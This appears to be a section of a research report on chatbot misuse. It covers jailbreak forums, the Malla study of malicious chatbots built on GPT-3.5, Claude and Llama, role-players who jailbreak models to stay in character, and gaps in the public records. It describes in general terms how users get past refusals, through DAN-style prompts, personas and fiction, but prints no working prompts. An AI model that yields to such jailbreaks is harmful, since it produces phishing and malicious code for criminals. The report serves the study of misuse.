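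DAN, the most famous of these prompts, had lost most of its effect by late 2024, when Unit 42 ran its tests. The communities still exist. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) reports that one Reddit forum for jailbreaking Claude has 37,000 weekly visitors but only 148 weekly contributions. Personas and fiction also remain popular. They appeared in 51% of the adversarial conversations in a red-teaming contest described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), though contestants may choose differently from ordinary users.

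### What malicious chatbots ran on

Someone who wants help with a crime can jailbreak a model that refuses or find one that doesn't. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 chatbots from 2023 that produced malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Fourteen were for sale on underground markets and forums, and the other 198 were free public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, where anyone can publish a chatbot by adding instructions to an existing model.

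Of the 198 public projects, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, 16 on Anthropic's Claude models and 6 on GPT-4. Only two used an open-weight model, Pygmalion-13B, a derivative of Meta's Llama popular for role-play. The researchers recovered jailbreak prompts from nearly all the projects.

Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services for sale. Four apparently relied on jailbreak prompts, and a fifth also ran on GPT-3.5. Three used older OpenAI models that the researchers class as uncensored, though OpenAI never published their weights. Only FreedomGPT ran on an open-weight model, a version of Llama 2 without safeguards.

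In this sample, people misusing models mostly chose closed ones. Quality may be one reason, since the older OpenAI models wrote better malicious code and phishing material than the two open-weight models. The search may also have missed open-weight misuse, because it covered Poe and FlowGPT, which offered easy access to closed models. A criminal with a private copy of Llama had no need to publish a chatbot on either site.

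Sellers who relied on closed models could also lose access to them. Three services stopped working when OpenAI retired the older models they used in January 2024, while FreedomGPT, which used an open-weight model, was still running that March. Open-weight models have since become far more capable, and removing their refusals now takes minutes, so misusers may be more likely to choose them today. The 2026 forum discussions about jailbreaking GLM-5.2 for hacking suggest this, but nobody has published a comparable count.

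Many of the services were also poor products. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access, although WormGPT took in about $28,000 in two months. In a trial, 83 participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of those from other sources. The trial hid senders' addresses, so it tested only the text.

### Role-play users

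Far more people role-play than buy such services, and most who role-play want a story. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter traffic and put role-play at about 52% of the tokens that open models handled, compared with 15% to 20% for programming. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games and 15.4% under adult content.

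These are shares of text rather than of people, and a long story uses many more tokens than a quick question because software usually sends the earlier conversation to the model again with each new message. The categories come from an automatic classifier run on the start of about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to it. OpenRouter's data also excludes models that people run at home. By contrast, Anthropic found that companionship and role-play made up less than 0.5% of conversations on Claude's own app, according to ChinaTalk.

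Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-players because they are easier to customise and often have weaker content filters. This is an interpretation, since their data don't include refusals. But open models' share of role-play tokens did grow in 2025, as closed models' share fell from about 70% in May to 42% late in the year.

Role-players write long instructions to keep a model in character, and some learn to jailbreak it, because refusals and sudden shifts back to a careful assistant's voice interrupt the story. ChinaTalk interviewed a Chinese fiction writer, under the pseudonym Dun, who moved between several role-play sites, became skilled at jailbreaking and shared prompts, often for romantic characters, with thousands of followers. Dun later stopped writing sexual characters, partly out of concern for children.

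Role-players complain that sites keep changing their moderation rules. When the rules tighten, some move to other sites and some run a model themselves. According to Dun, adults tend to use less moderated websites such as Rubii and Mufy, while teenagers favour the big companies' apps. SillyTavern gives people more control but is hard to install, and Dun describes its users as a separate, more technical group. The Chinese role-players ChinaTalk spoke to mostly preferred closed American models, so not everyone who leaves a strict site switches to an open-weight model.

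On July 15, 2026, China tightened its rules to forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, and ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew some companion features in response. This was a chance to measure how many users move elsewhere. ChinaTalk's ten interviews, some with researchers and journalists, describe the ways people do this but can't show how many use each one.

### Harm with and without a refusal

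To blame a documented harm on weak refusals in an open-weight model, an investigator needs to know which model the product was running at the time and whether the user got past a refusal. Public accounts often leave out one or both of these facts.

FreedomGPT runs on a known open-weight model, but the seller chose one without refusals, so users had none to bypass. Lin and colleagues showed that it could produce malicious material but did not show that any customer had used it against anyone.

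In other cases, the conversation may never have called for a refusal. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide that February. Her complaint centres on his attachment to a chatbot character, not on a jailbreak. The case is poor evidence about open-weight models because he died about five months before the company announced that it would make greater use of other developers' models.

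Dun met children on the apps Maoxiang and Xingye who were struggling with bullying or psychological problems. Some became furious when reminded that their characters were fictional. It is unclear whether the apps worsened the children's problems or gave them some relief. It is also unclear whether either app ran on published weights. More reliable refusals would do little for these children, because they haven't asked for anything forbidden.

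### What the records leave out

Companies rarely publish conversation logs, partly because the logs contain people's private lives. Even Meta's red-teaming results came out only through a lawsuit.

The logs available to researchers come from unusual groups. ShareGPT encouraged people to post their "wildest" conversations, and people at the DEF CON events had come to test models. None of the six collections that Creo and colleagues used comes from a companion app. Researchers also have difficulty following one person over time. After filtering, the larger WildChat release contains 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million IP addresses, or about 1.4 per address. It would therefore seldom show someone returning day after day to improve an attack.

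Even a complete log may list the wrong model. Zhou and colleagues point out that a company renting a model through a reseller can't verify which model it is getting without extra technical checks.

Successful misuse is especially hard to count because a person who gets help with a crime has good reason to keep quiet. Lin and colleagues could find sellers because sellers have to advertise, but someone who runs an altered model for their own use has no need to, and the only log of the conversation may be on their own computer.
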